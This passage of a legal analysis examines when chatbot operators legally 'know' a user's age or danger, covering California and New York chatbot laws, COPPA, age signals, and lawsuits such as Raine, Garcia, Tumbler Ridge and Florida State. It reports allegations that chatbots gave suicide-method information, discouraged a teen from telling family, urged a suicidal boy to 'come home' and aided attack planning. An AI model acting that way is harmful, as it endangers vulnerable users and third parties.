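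Padilla asked for AB 2023 to be set aside. His own SB 1119, which covered much the same ground, passed the next day. *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla) lists him, Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as the bill's authors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI.

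SB 1119 deletes the three duties towards known minors, which also removes the dispute about "knows". Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator can now either determine each user's age by methods set out in other Californian laws or give all its users the protections meant for children.

Under the second option, certain default settings have to stay on unless the operator has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". This reverses the usual incentive, because an operator that knows nothing about its users has to treat them all as children, whereas under SB 243 it has no special duties towards any of them. An adult who wants the settings off has to give the operator evidence that they are not a child.

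The new protections also suit turn 60 much better than the old ones. Operators that allow children must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging a child to engage in disordered eating, as clinical standards define it. It's debatable whether helping with a week-long fast counts as encouragement, but the law at least covers the subject. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, and prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones.

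By default, operators must also switch off persistent memory (the use of old conversations in new ones) for children, except for information needed to keep the child safe. So if the eighth-grader mentioned school in March and asked about fasting in May, the product could still use her school year in the May conversation, though the law doesn't clearly require it to.

On its face, SB 1119 leaves a gap in the first half of 2027, when neither the old duties nor the new ones apply. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, and SB 1119 sets no other date for deleting the old duties, but the new protections do not start until July 1, 2027. A user who stated her age in March 2027 would have less protection under these two laws than one who did so in November 2026.

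### An age signal from the phone

The main method for determining ages under SB 1119 comes from the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Newsom signed in October 2025. From 2027, companies such as Apple and Google must ask whoever sets up a device to state the user's age, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws*. The device or app store then passes an age bracket to app developers. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* lists four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adults.

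A developer has to request this signal when someone downloads and launches its app. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the law treats a developer that receives a signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range on every platform and at every point of access to the app, "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal".

If the eighth-grader's phone reports "13 to 15", the operator has actual knowledge of her age range before she types anything, and would still have that knowledge if she later used the same chatbot on a laptop. California's rule depends only on receipt of the signal, so nobody has to prove that an employee looked at it. Turn 3 and the model's handling of it therefore become irrelevant. The European Union used a similar technique for clear reports of illegal content, but its rule still depends on what a diligent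 company could recognise from the report.

The signal could also matter under federal law. A developer that requests an age bracket and gets "under 13" has asked for and received age information, which is very nearly the FTC's description of actual knowledge.

A signal is only as accurate as what somebody entered during set-up. If the eighth-grader's father set up her phone with his own date of birth, the signal identifies her as an adult, and the law treats the operator as having actual knowledge that she is one. In ordinary speech, nobody can know something that is false, but "knowledge" here is just the name of a legal status that comes with the signal.

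Turn 3 matters again in this case. As signed in 2025, the Act makes the signal the primary indicator of a user's age, but a developer that has "internal clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different must rely on that information instead. "I'm in eighth grade" might not be clear and convincing by itself, but it probably would be together with mentions of a locker combination, a homeroom teacher and a parent's bedtime rule.

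No court has yet had to decide whether, under this exception, an operator "has" information that no employee has read. The managers of Intel's retirement plans lost a similar argument when they claimed that Sulyma "had" the knowledge in disclosures he hadn't read. But that dispute was about knowledge, whereas this exception refers to information, and the operator plainly has the text of turn 3 in its database. Among the laws compared here, this one's wording gives the eighth-grader her best argument that an unread message should change how the operator treats her. The operator can reply that a neighbouring provision forbids it to *wilfully* disregard such information, which suggests that somebody has to be aware of it first.

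### Other triggers

When a developer can't get an age from the signal, SB 1119 refers it to a 2024 California law on addictive social media feeds. Until the end of 2026, that law as enacted lets a company show such a feed to anyone it doesn't actually know to be a minor. From 2027, it requires the company to have first reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, so not knowing the user's age is no longer enough.

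New York's companion chatbot law, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) compares with SB 243, is simpler. It requires regular reminders to every user that the chatbot isn't human, so the operator doesn't need to know anyone's age. Treating all users alike works well for a reminder, which barely inconveniences adults. It would be much harder to defend for California's two-hour daily limit, and an operator that applied the limit to everyone would probably lose customers to competitors that checked ages.

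The table assumes that the chatbot counts as a companion chatbot, that nobody has read the conversation and that no classifier has flagged it.

| Law | What triggers it | The eighth-grader at turn 60 |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Actual knowledge that a user is under 13, or a service directed to children | She is probably too old; a sixth-grader would have an arguable case |
| SB 243, until the end of 2026 | The operator "knows" that the user is a minor | Probably not triggered, unless "knows" includes "should have known" |
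| SB 300, never enacted | Actual knowledge that the user is a minor | Probably not triggered |
| AB 1043, from 2027 | Receipt of an age signal | Actual knowledge if her phone reports 13 to 15; if it reports an adult, turn 3 may override the signal |
| SB 1119, protections from July 2027 | An age determination, or a decision to protect all users | Protected, unless the operator may rely on a false adult signal |
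| New York's companion law | Use of the chatbot | Applies whatever her age |

### Can a prediction be knowledge?

Age signals won't reach every user, and many will be wrong, so operators also estimate ages from behaviour. OpenAI's descriptions of its system for ChatGPT list the signals it uses but give no error rates. This is a serious omission because such a system produces a probability, and the operator has to choose how high that probability must be before an account gets the version for teenagers.

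An operator is more likely to learn that it has mistaken an adult for a child than the reverse. An adult whom ChatGPT has placed in the under-18 version has good reason to correct the error, and can do so with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company. A 15-year-old classified as an adult is unlikely to complain. An operator that judged its system by users' complaints could therefore underestimate how many children it had missed.

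Some invented numbers show how much a flag and a statement each contribute. Suppose again that 5% of users are minors, so that the odds that a given user is a minor are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An age classifier flags 90% of minors and 10% of adults, which makes a flag nine times as likely for a minor. Suppose also that a sentence such as "I'm in eighth grade" appears in 2% of minors' conversations and 0.02% of adults', so that it is a hundred times as likely for a minor. If the two kinds of evidence are independent for users of the same age group, the odds multiply:

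odds of being a minor = (1/19) × 9 × 100 = 900/19

Together, the flag and the statement give a probability of about 98% that the user is a child. With the flag alone the odds are 9 to 19, or about 32%, and with the statement alone they are 100 to 19, or about 84%, so the statement in turn 3 is much stronger evidence than the classifier's flag. OpenAI's system already takes a user's stated age into account, so an operator that multiplied its result by the weight of the same statement would mistakenly count turn 3 twice.

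Even a 98% probability might not amount to knowledge. Philosophers often discuss a lottery with a million tickets. The holder of one ticket can be 99.9999% sure of losing, yet most people would say she doesn't *know* she has lost until she sees the result. If she reads the winning number in a newspaper, they'd say she does know, although newspapers misprint numbers more often than one time in a million. The important difference seems to be whether the evidence depends on the fact. The newspaper would normally have printed a different number if her ticket had won, whereas the odds would have been the same.

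Turn 3 is more like the newspaper, since the user wrote that sentence because she was in eighth grade. A prediction based on homework questions at four in the afternoon is closer to the lottery, though not as bad, because a user's age affects what she asks and when. The FTC's guidance fits this distinction well. Under the guidance, an operator has actual knowledge when a user gives a birth year that merely "suggests" she is under 13, so certainty isn't required. But in all of its examples about users' ages, somebody tells the operator something.

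In law, a high score that nobody has looked at is probably not actual knowledge, unless a statute treats it as such. The operator's legal risk increases when a manager sees the score. A manager who reads that an account has a 98% chance of belonging to a minor believes there is a high probability that the user is a child, which is the first part of the test for wilful blindness. Cancelling a follow-up check to avoid confirming this could meet the second part.

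Moving a user into a teen version can be weak evidence that the operator believed the user was a child, because the operator may have moved the user out of caution. OpenAI is committed to giving users the safer version when it is unsure. If an operator moved every user with more than a 20% probability of being a child, most of the users it moved could be adults, and a lawyer couldn't infer that the operator thought a particular user was a child. If it moved only users above 95%, the inference would be strong. To judge the strength of the inference, a lawyer would need a log that records the threshold as well as the move.

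Under SB 1119, operators that allow children will have to publish how they identify a user "likely to be a child" and what they do next. A prediction can meet the "likely" standard. Publication also lets prosecutors compare what an operator did about an account with what it had said it would do.

### The October 2026 lawsuits

Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of doing too little to find out which of its users are children. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. A day earlier, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court in California over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

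The states mainly charge that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They count the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ among the reassurances they call a façade. To win on this charge, they don't have to show that OpenAI knew any particular user's age, because a rating can mislead a parent even if the company never learns that her child has installed the app. The ratings also make it hard for OpenAI to deny that it expected teenagers, though that general knowledge wouldn't identify the eighth-grader.

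Their second charge, which is closer to the problem of turn 3, is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to assess whether users were children. In substance, they claim that OpenAI should have known it had child users. That claim would be difficult to make under COPPA against a general-audience service, which has no duty to investigate ages, so much depends on which law a state relies on. Montana, for example, makes claims under its own privacy law. The family in the class action can't sue under COPPA, since only the FTC and the states can enforce it.

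OpenAI could answer the second charge by pointing to its age prediction and its teen version of ChatGPT as appropriate steps. But age prediction could also help the plaintiffs, because a company that predicts its users' ages has scores for individual accounts. If these cases get past motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can ask for those scores, the thresholds and any internal tests of how many children the system missed.

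## When does a disclosure of danger create a duty to act?

An operator can know about a danger and still have no legal duty to act. Suppose the eighth-grader had written at turn 3 that she wanted to die, or that she was going to hurt a classmate, and an employee had read the message within a minute. The operator would have known about the danger, but a court would still have to decide whether the operator owed a duty to her or to the classmate, because American law does not generally require people who learn of a danger to try to prevent it.

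### Why knowledge is not enough

Under section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's older summary of the law on civil wrongs, realising that somebody needs help does not in itself create a duty to provide it. In the textbook example, a strong swimmer sits on a pier and watches a stranger drown. Her family can't successfully sue him, even if he could easily have saved her.

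The swimmer does have a duty to act if he knocked her into the water, because people who create a danger have to take reasonable care to limit it. He also has one if he is the lifeguard. Lawyers use the term "special relationships" for those that carry a duty to protect, such as between a school and its pupils or a hotel and its guests. He can also take on a duty by starting a rescue, if he then carelessly leaves her worse off or if other people held back because they relied on him.

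In a lawsuit about a chatbot, the operator will usually compare itself to a bystander who sees a stranger drowning and has no legal duty to help. The plaintiffs will answer that the chatbot's replies helped cause the harm. If they can prove that, they don't need to show a special relationship, and it matters much less whether any employee knew about the conversation.

### Tarasoff and its limits

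The best-known case about a special relationship is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered the staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

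The California Supreme Court held that her parents could sue the therapists, though not the police, who had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. Under the court's rule, a duty to protect has three elements:

1. The defendant is a therapist and the dangerous person is the therapist's patient.
2. The therapist determines that the patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined this by the standards of the profession.
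3. The victim is foreseeable.

The therapist must then take reasonable care, which may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else that the circumstances require.

The second element covers both actual awareness and what a competent therapist would have concluded. Justice Mosk, who agreed with only part of the decision, objected to the competent-therapist standard. He would have held these therapists liable because they had predicted violence, but he thought psychiatrists were too bad at predicting it for a court to penalise them for failing to do so. Justice Clark dissented, partly because patients who feared disclosure might stop confiding in therapists or never seek treatment. Both objections apply to chatbots. Classifiers also make many mistakes about rare events, and some people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will find out.

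Later decisions and laws narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood. The county released him and he killed a boy. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone identifiable. In 1985 California's legislature protected therapists from liability unless the patient has communicated to them a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

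California's courts have also been reluctant to require disclosures about suicide. *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) held that a psychiatrist had no *Tarasoff* duty to warn a suicidal patient's parents, though a psychiatrist must treat such a patient with reasonable care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. An operator could argue that its chatbot is more like a church counsellor than a psychiatrist. However, *Nally* concerned a failure to refer, and most suits over chatbots are also about what the chatbot told the user.

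A court might recognise a new special relationship between an operator and its users, as the California Supreme Court did in 2018 for universities and their students in the classroom, after a student at UCLA stabbed a classmate. The court emphasised that students depend on the university, that the university has some control over their safety, and that they form a limited group. A chatbot's users may depend on it heavily, but they number in the hundreds of millions. An operator can close an account but has little control over what the user does afterwards.

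In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a website's operator owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he had met through the site. The site had only passed on other people's messages, and it treated every subject the same way. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the decision helps chatbot operators less than it might seem to.

### Tumbler Ridge, where people read the chats

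On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

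Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. The category was "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the complaints described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Staff debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Altman later apologised publicly for not alerting the police.

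The parties disagree about how OpenAI made its decision. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that leaders overruled them. In thirty complaints filed on September 2, 2026, plaintiffs also allege that the team responsible for public relations, under chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, made the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that politics or public relations played any part. In his statement as Bond quotes it, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended calling the RCMP.

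Because employees reviewed the account, the families don't need to prove that a model's input counts as the company's knowledge, but they still have to prove what the employees knew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. The reviewers knew that she had described gun violence. It is much less clear whether they knew of a plan, since she may not have had one until months later.

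If the allegations are true, the case closely resembles *Tarasoff*, in which Moore also thought the danger was real and his superior also stopped further action. An employee's knowledge of what a user wrote can count as the company's, but a judgement that the user is dangerous is partly a prediction, and two people who have read the same chats can disagree. After the shooting, OpenAI said that the account had not at the time met its referral threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. A court that accepted the analogy with therapists would have to decide whether the company "determined" that she was dangerous when its investigators thought so, or only when somebody with authority to call the police agreed.

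OpenAI rejects the analogy in a motion to dismiss that Bot Mutiny covered on December 7, 2026, citing TechCrunch. It argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The company is disputing both that it had that kind of relationship with the user and that there was an identifiable victim. Whether a victim was identifiable depends on the chats. If Van Rootselaar named her school, a court might well consider its students and staff identifiable. If she described only imaginary shootings, the *Thompson* decision would favour OpenAI.

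OpenAI also defends how ChatGPT answered her. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the company's own count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI adds that she complained about newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of safer replies, and that her use then fell by over 90%.

These figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, though we would need the total number of prompts to judge how consistently it refused. They help less on the question of what the company should have known. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, but software could easily have counted 1,800 refusals to one user. A lawyer for the families could ask why no such count led OpenAI to the second account.

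Banning the first account may even have made the danger harder to see. The ban stopped her from using the tool for a time, but once she had a new account, anyone reviewing her chats would have needed to connect the new ones with the old to see the whole pattern. The News International reports that OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

The plaintiffs also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. British Columbia, which filed its own suit in September, argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (complaint quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). That may be right, but Moore did contact the police about Poddar, and they let him go. Establishing what the RCMP would have done in June 2025 requires evidence from the RCMP.

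It is also uncertain which country's law and courts will decide the cases. In September, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Canada's Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Jones* (1999) that a psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer may break confidentiality when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, but it did not hold that the psychiatrist must. By early December 2026, the California court had ruled against sealing the chats but had not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

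### Florida State, where OpenAI says it could not have known

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University. Reports differ on whether five or six others were injured, and the accused, Phoenix Ikner, faces seven counts of attempted murder. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* reports that he had more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over roughly 18 months, or about 29 a day.

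According to Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities have disclosed that ChatGPT gave Ikner information about weapons and about times and places on campus. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI. Another victim's suit describes Ikner's later questions as "unmistakable pre-attack research". In a statement carried by Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. It also says it identified an account believed to be Ikner's and passed information about it to the police.

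As far as is publicly known, no OpenAI employee read these chats before the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it "could not have known" what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Joshi has said that "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before. That is knowledge about users in general, and OpenAI could not have used it to identify which of them to report.

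"Could not have known" is a stronger claim than "did not know". The information was in OpenAI's systems, and its classifiers flagged Van Rootselaar's account two months after the Florida shooting. A court could reasonably ask whether the classifiers scored Ikner's messages and, if so, how highly. OpenAI's best answer may be that the alarming messages were a tiny share of the 16,000 and that questions about guns are common in the United States. Asking when a building is busy or asking about ammunition is ordinary on its own, so somebody would have had to read the questions together, and in order, to see the danger.

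A lawyer for the other victim told the Miami Herald that OpenAI is "not off the hook" if it turned a blind eye. Under the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness, the lawyer would have to show that someone at OpenAI believed an attack by this user was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

The analogy with psychotherapists wouldn't help Joshi much, because a Florida appeal court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). She has a better argument under the state's ordinary negligence law, where someone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" generally owes a duty to the people in it, even without knowing who they are. Joshi would need to persuade the court that releasing ChatGPT with weak safeguards created such a risk, and that a user's crime does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI also invokes free speech. Law360's *Widow Says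 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the one at Florida State, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Aiding and abetting normally requires knowledge of the wrongdoing, so this claim is probably harder to prove than one about unsafe design.

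### Raine, where software recorded the danger

Users who disclose that they are a danger to themselves are also the potential victims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that over several months he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and earlier attempts and sent it photographs of his injuries. It also alleges that the chatbot gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

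According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet the last photograph he sent, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age.

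If these figures are right, software had repeatedly registered that he was in danger and that he was 16, yet the conversations went on. A weekly count of flags would have shown how quickly the danger was growing, even though the classifier missed the final photograph. If OpenAI's systems generated the scores as he wrote, they are evidence of what the company had on record, but if a lawyer obtained them afterwards by running the same software on the saved chats, they show only what OpenAI could have detected.

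In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that a "full reading" of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. As with the refusals in the Tumbler Ridge case, the referrals support OpenAI on what caused the death but also suggest that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times. The parents can accept the figure and still ask why ChatGPT never did more than repeat the advice.

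Their main claims don't require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about their son. They argue that the product was defectively designed because it encouraged dependence and kept engaging with a user in crisis, and that OpenAI failed to warn of these risks. In an amended complaint, they also accuse the company of deliberately weakening its safeguards before their son died. That claim depends on what managers knew about the product.

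### Garcia, and what a court has decided about defects

The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had told one character about suicidal thoughts and that it had asked whether he had a plan. In their last exchange, he wrote about "coming home" to the character, and it urged him to.

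A classifier that scored each message separately would rate those final words as harmless, but they are alarming when read with the earlier conversations about suicide. Garcia's case relied on the chats themselves, not on a history of risk scores like the one in the Raines' complaint.

Judge Anne Conway denied most of the company's motion to dismiss on May 21, 2025, in an order that Garcia (2025) cited in her testimony to the US Senate. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the chats. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged negligence because the company created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, so the claim did not depend on whether an employee had read Sewell's messages. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

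Knowledge mattered more for the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, whose founders had worked at Google. The judge found it plausible that Google actually knew the company was distributing a defective product. Again, this knowledge was about the product, not about Sewell.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so these allegations had not been proved. The company sought an early appeal on the free-speech question, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported it in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, which left Conway's order influential but not reviewed by a higher court.

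The claims in these cases require quite different kinds of knowledge. The table gives the usual rules, which vary somewhat between states.

| Claim | What the company must have known |
|---|---|
| Failure to warn police or a victim, on the *Tarasoff* model | That this user was dangerous, or in some states what it should have concluded; a special relationship is also needed |
| Aiding and abetting | That someone was committing a wrong, which it then helped |
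| Negligent design | What it should have foreseen about users in general |
| Strict liability for a defective design | Usually nothing about this user; the product's risks and safety matter most |
| Strict liability for missing warnings | Risks that were known or knowable when it supplied the product |

This helps to explain why families who sue over a suicide rely so heavily on claims about a product's design. A lawsuit described by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, shows that such a claim can be made without a disclosure. Mathias Habib, who was 15, had no history of mental illness, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. If his own messages gave the company little sign of danger, a claim that it failed to react to them would be weak, and a claim that the product shouldn't hold such conversations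 with a 15-year-old would be much stronger.

His family's lawyers expect the case to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco for product-liability suits over ChatGPT. A federal judge has also let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue. Courthouse News reports that the dispute was about whether the suit should wait for a parallel case in state court. The decision did not settle whether operators owe a duty to users or to the people users harm.

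### Duties that begin when a user expresses suicidal thoughts

Legislatures can avoid most of these arguments by requiring a safeguard in advance. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, does this for suicide. It bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express any of these. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

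The duty covers users of every age. The same section imposes extra duties only for a user "the operator knows is a minor", so the legislature evidently chose not to require knowledge for this one. An operator could not defend itself by showing that no employee had read a suicidal message.

Software still has to recognise the message, and the law's wording leaves room for dispute when it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot has a good protocol but misses one user's indirect remark about not being around next year. The operator could argue that it maintained a protocol and that no system catches everything. The user's family would answer that the law requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal ideation. It is also unclear what "expresses" covers. Sewell's message about coming home might qualify if read with his earlier chats, but hardly by itself. The eighth-grader's request for a week-long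 fast probably would not qualify, unless a court counted extreme dieting as self-harm.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is similar, but it deals with detection more directly.

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm |
| What the protocol must do | Prevent such content and refer the user to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address such statements, and refer the user to crisis services |
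| Does the operator have to know? | No | No |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation | The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |

The "reasonable efforts" standard gives New York's operators a clearer defence when a decent system misses something. It also lets the attorney general argue that a crude keyword list is not reasonable when better classifiers are available.

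Neither law requires the operator to tell a parent or the police. Both protocols only have to refer the user to help, which ChatGPT allegedly did repeatedly for Raine. Because the protocols cover only suicide and self-harm, they wouldn't have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's descriptions of gun violence.

From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, without identifying users, and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The referral counts will need careful interpretation, since an operator whose software misses half the suicidal messages will report fewer referrals than a similar operator whose software catches nearly all of them.

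### When companies tell parents or the police

Beyond these laws, operators mostly set their own rules for contacting anyone other than the user. OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to the user. It said in April 2026 that it notifies the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it told the Canadian government it had made its criteria more flexible, because users may not mention a target, a method and a time. It also said it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

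OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company was not referring adults at risk of suicide to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For teenagers, its parental controls can alert a parent by email, text message or phone notification if its systems detect signs of acute distress and trained reviewers agree. This works only if the parent has already linked an account to the teenager's. OpenAI could know from turn 3 that the eighth-grader is about 13 and still not know whom to contact. The company has said it may involve the authorities if a teenager is in imminent danger and it cannot reach a parent.

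Such alerts could create a legal duty of their own. A parent who turns them on may check the child's phone less often. If OpenAI then carelessly failed to send one, the parent could compare OpenAI to the swimmer who began a rescue while others held back. The victims at Tumbler Ridge would find this harder to argue, since they probably didn't know that OpenAI was reviewing anyone's chats.

Anthropic, whose Claude app is for adults, uses a classifier to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and display a banner with crisis services. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters, so it no longer has to detect danger in those chats, as long as it can tell who is under 18.

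Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving the decision to companies. He told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from the product, and he favours requiring companies to report violent threats. Compulsory reporting would bar companies from keeping quiet to protect their image, but it would also give them a reason to report doubtful cases. Police would then receive the private conversations of many people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

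### How many disclosures are there?

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warned that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the estimate substantially.

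Spending five minutes on each of those users would take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time staff. That number is large but not impossible for a company of OpenAI's size. The task would be bigger in practice because reviewers would also have to read the software's false alarms.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else (both rates are invented). Among a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag about 4,990, so only about 21% of its flags would be right. A mistaken referral to a crisis line does little harm, which is a good reason for laws like SB 243 to require referrals without waiting for a person to check.

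Planned attacks are far rarer. If ten users in a million were planning one, and a more precise classifier caught nine of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest, sending every flag to the police would still produce about 1,000 unfounded reports for every nine real ones. An operator therefore has good reason to have people review flags for violence before it calls anyone. After that review, the operator can no longer claim that nobody at the company had read the chats.

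## Which rule should decide when a model's awareness triggers a duty?

Lawmakers have so far chosen different triggers for different duties. Under California's age-signal law, an operator knows a user's age range once it receives the signal. A therapist's duty under *Tarasoff* depends on what the therapist concluded or should have concluded, and the suicide protocols in California and New York apply whatever anybody knew. A court or legislature that wanted a general rule for chatbots would have at least five to choose from. The operator could owe a duty when:

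1. a person at the company was aware of the fact
2. the fact was in the log
3. the model represented the fact and used it
4. a reasonable operator would have detected the fact
5. the product behaved unsafely, whatever anyone knew

Four users help to show how the rules differ. In each case the operator has saved the conversation and no employee has read it.

- The eighth-grader asks at turn 60 for a week-long fast.
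- A man writes that he will kill himself tonight, and says how.
- A woman has mentioned a missed period, morning nausea and a sudden dislike of coffee. She now asks how to take some leftover isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. She hasn't said that she is pregnant.
- An office worker is writing a story whose narrator shoots his colleagues. The narrator has the user's own job, and one victim shares a first name with a manager he complained about last week.

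### A person was aware

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior proposes a version of the first rule for the duty to warn or protect. Lior would begin with the conversations that automated systems already flag as dangerous. A shorter article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), would limit the duty to cases where humans have also reviewed the flag.

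We usually blame people for doing nothing only if they knew enough to act. A reviewer can often tell a novelist from somebody planning an attack. Lior also thinks the duty would fit AI companies more easily than therapists, who must break confidentiality to give a warning. Even so, 29 American states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 more permit it, and four recognise no such duty.

Under this rule, the operator has no duty to any of the four users until somebody opens the chat. Lior recognises that companies might monitor less to avoid gaining knowledge, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness. That seems optimistic, since an operator that never monitored its chats would have no suspicion about any particular user.

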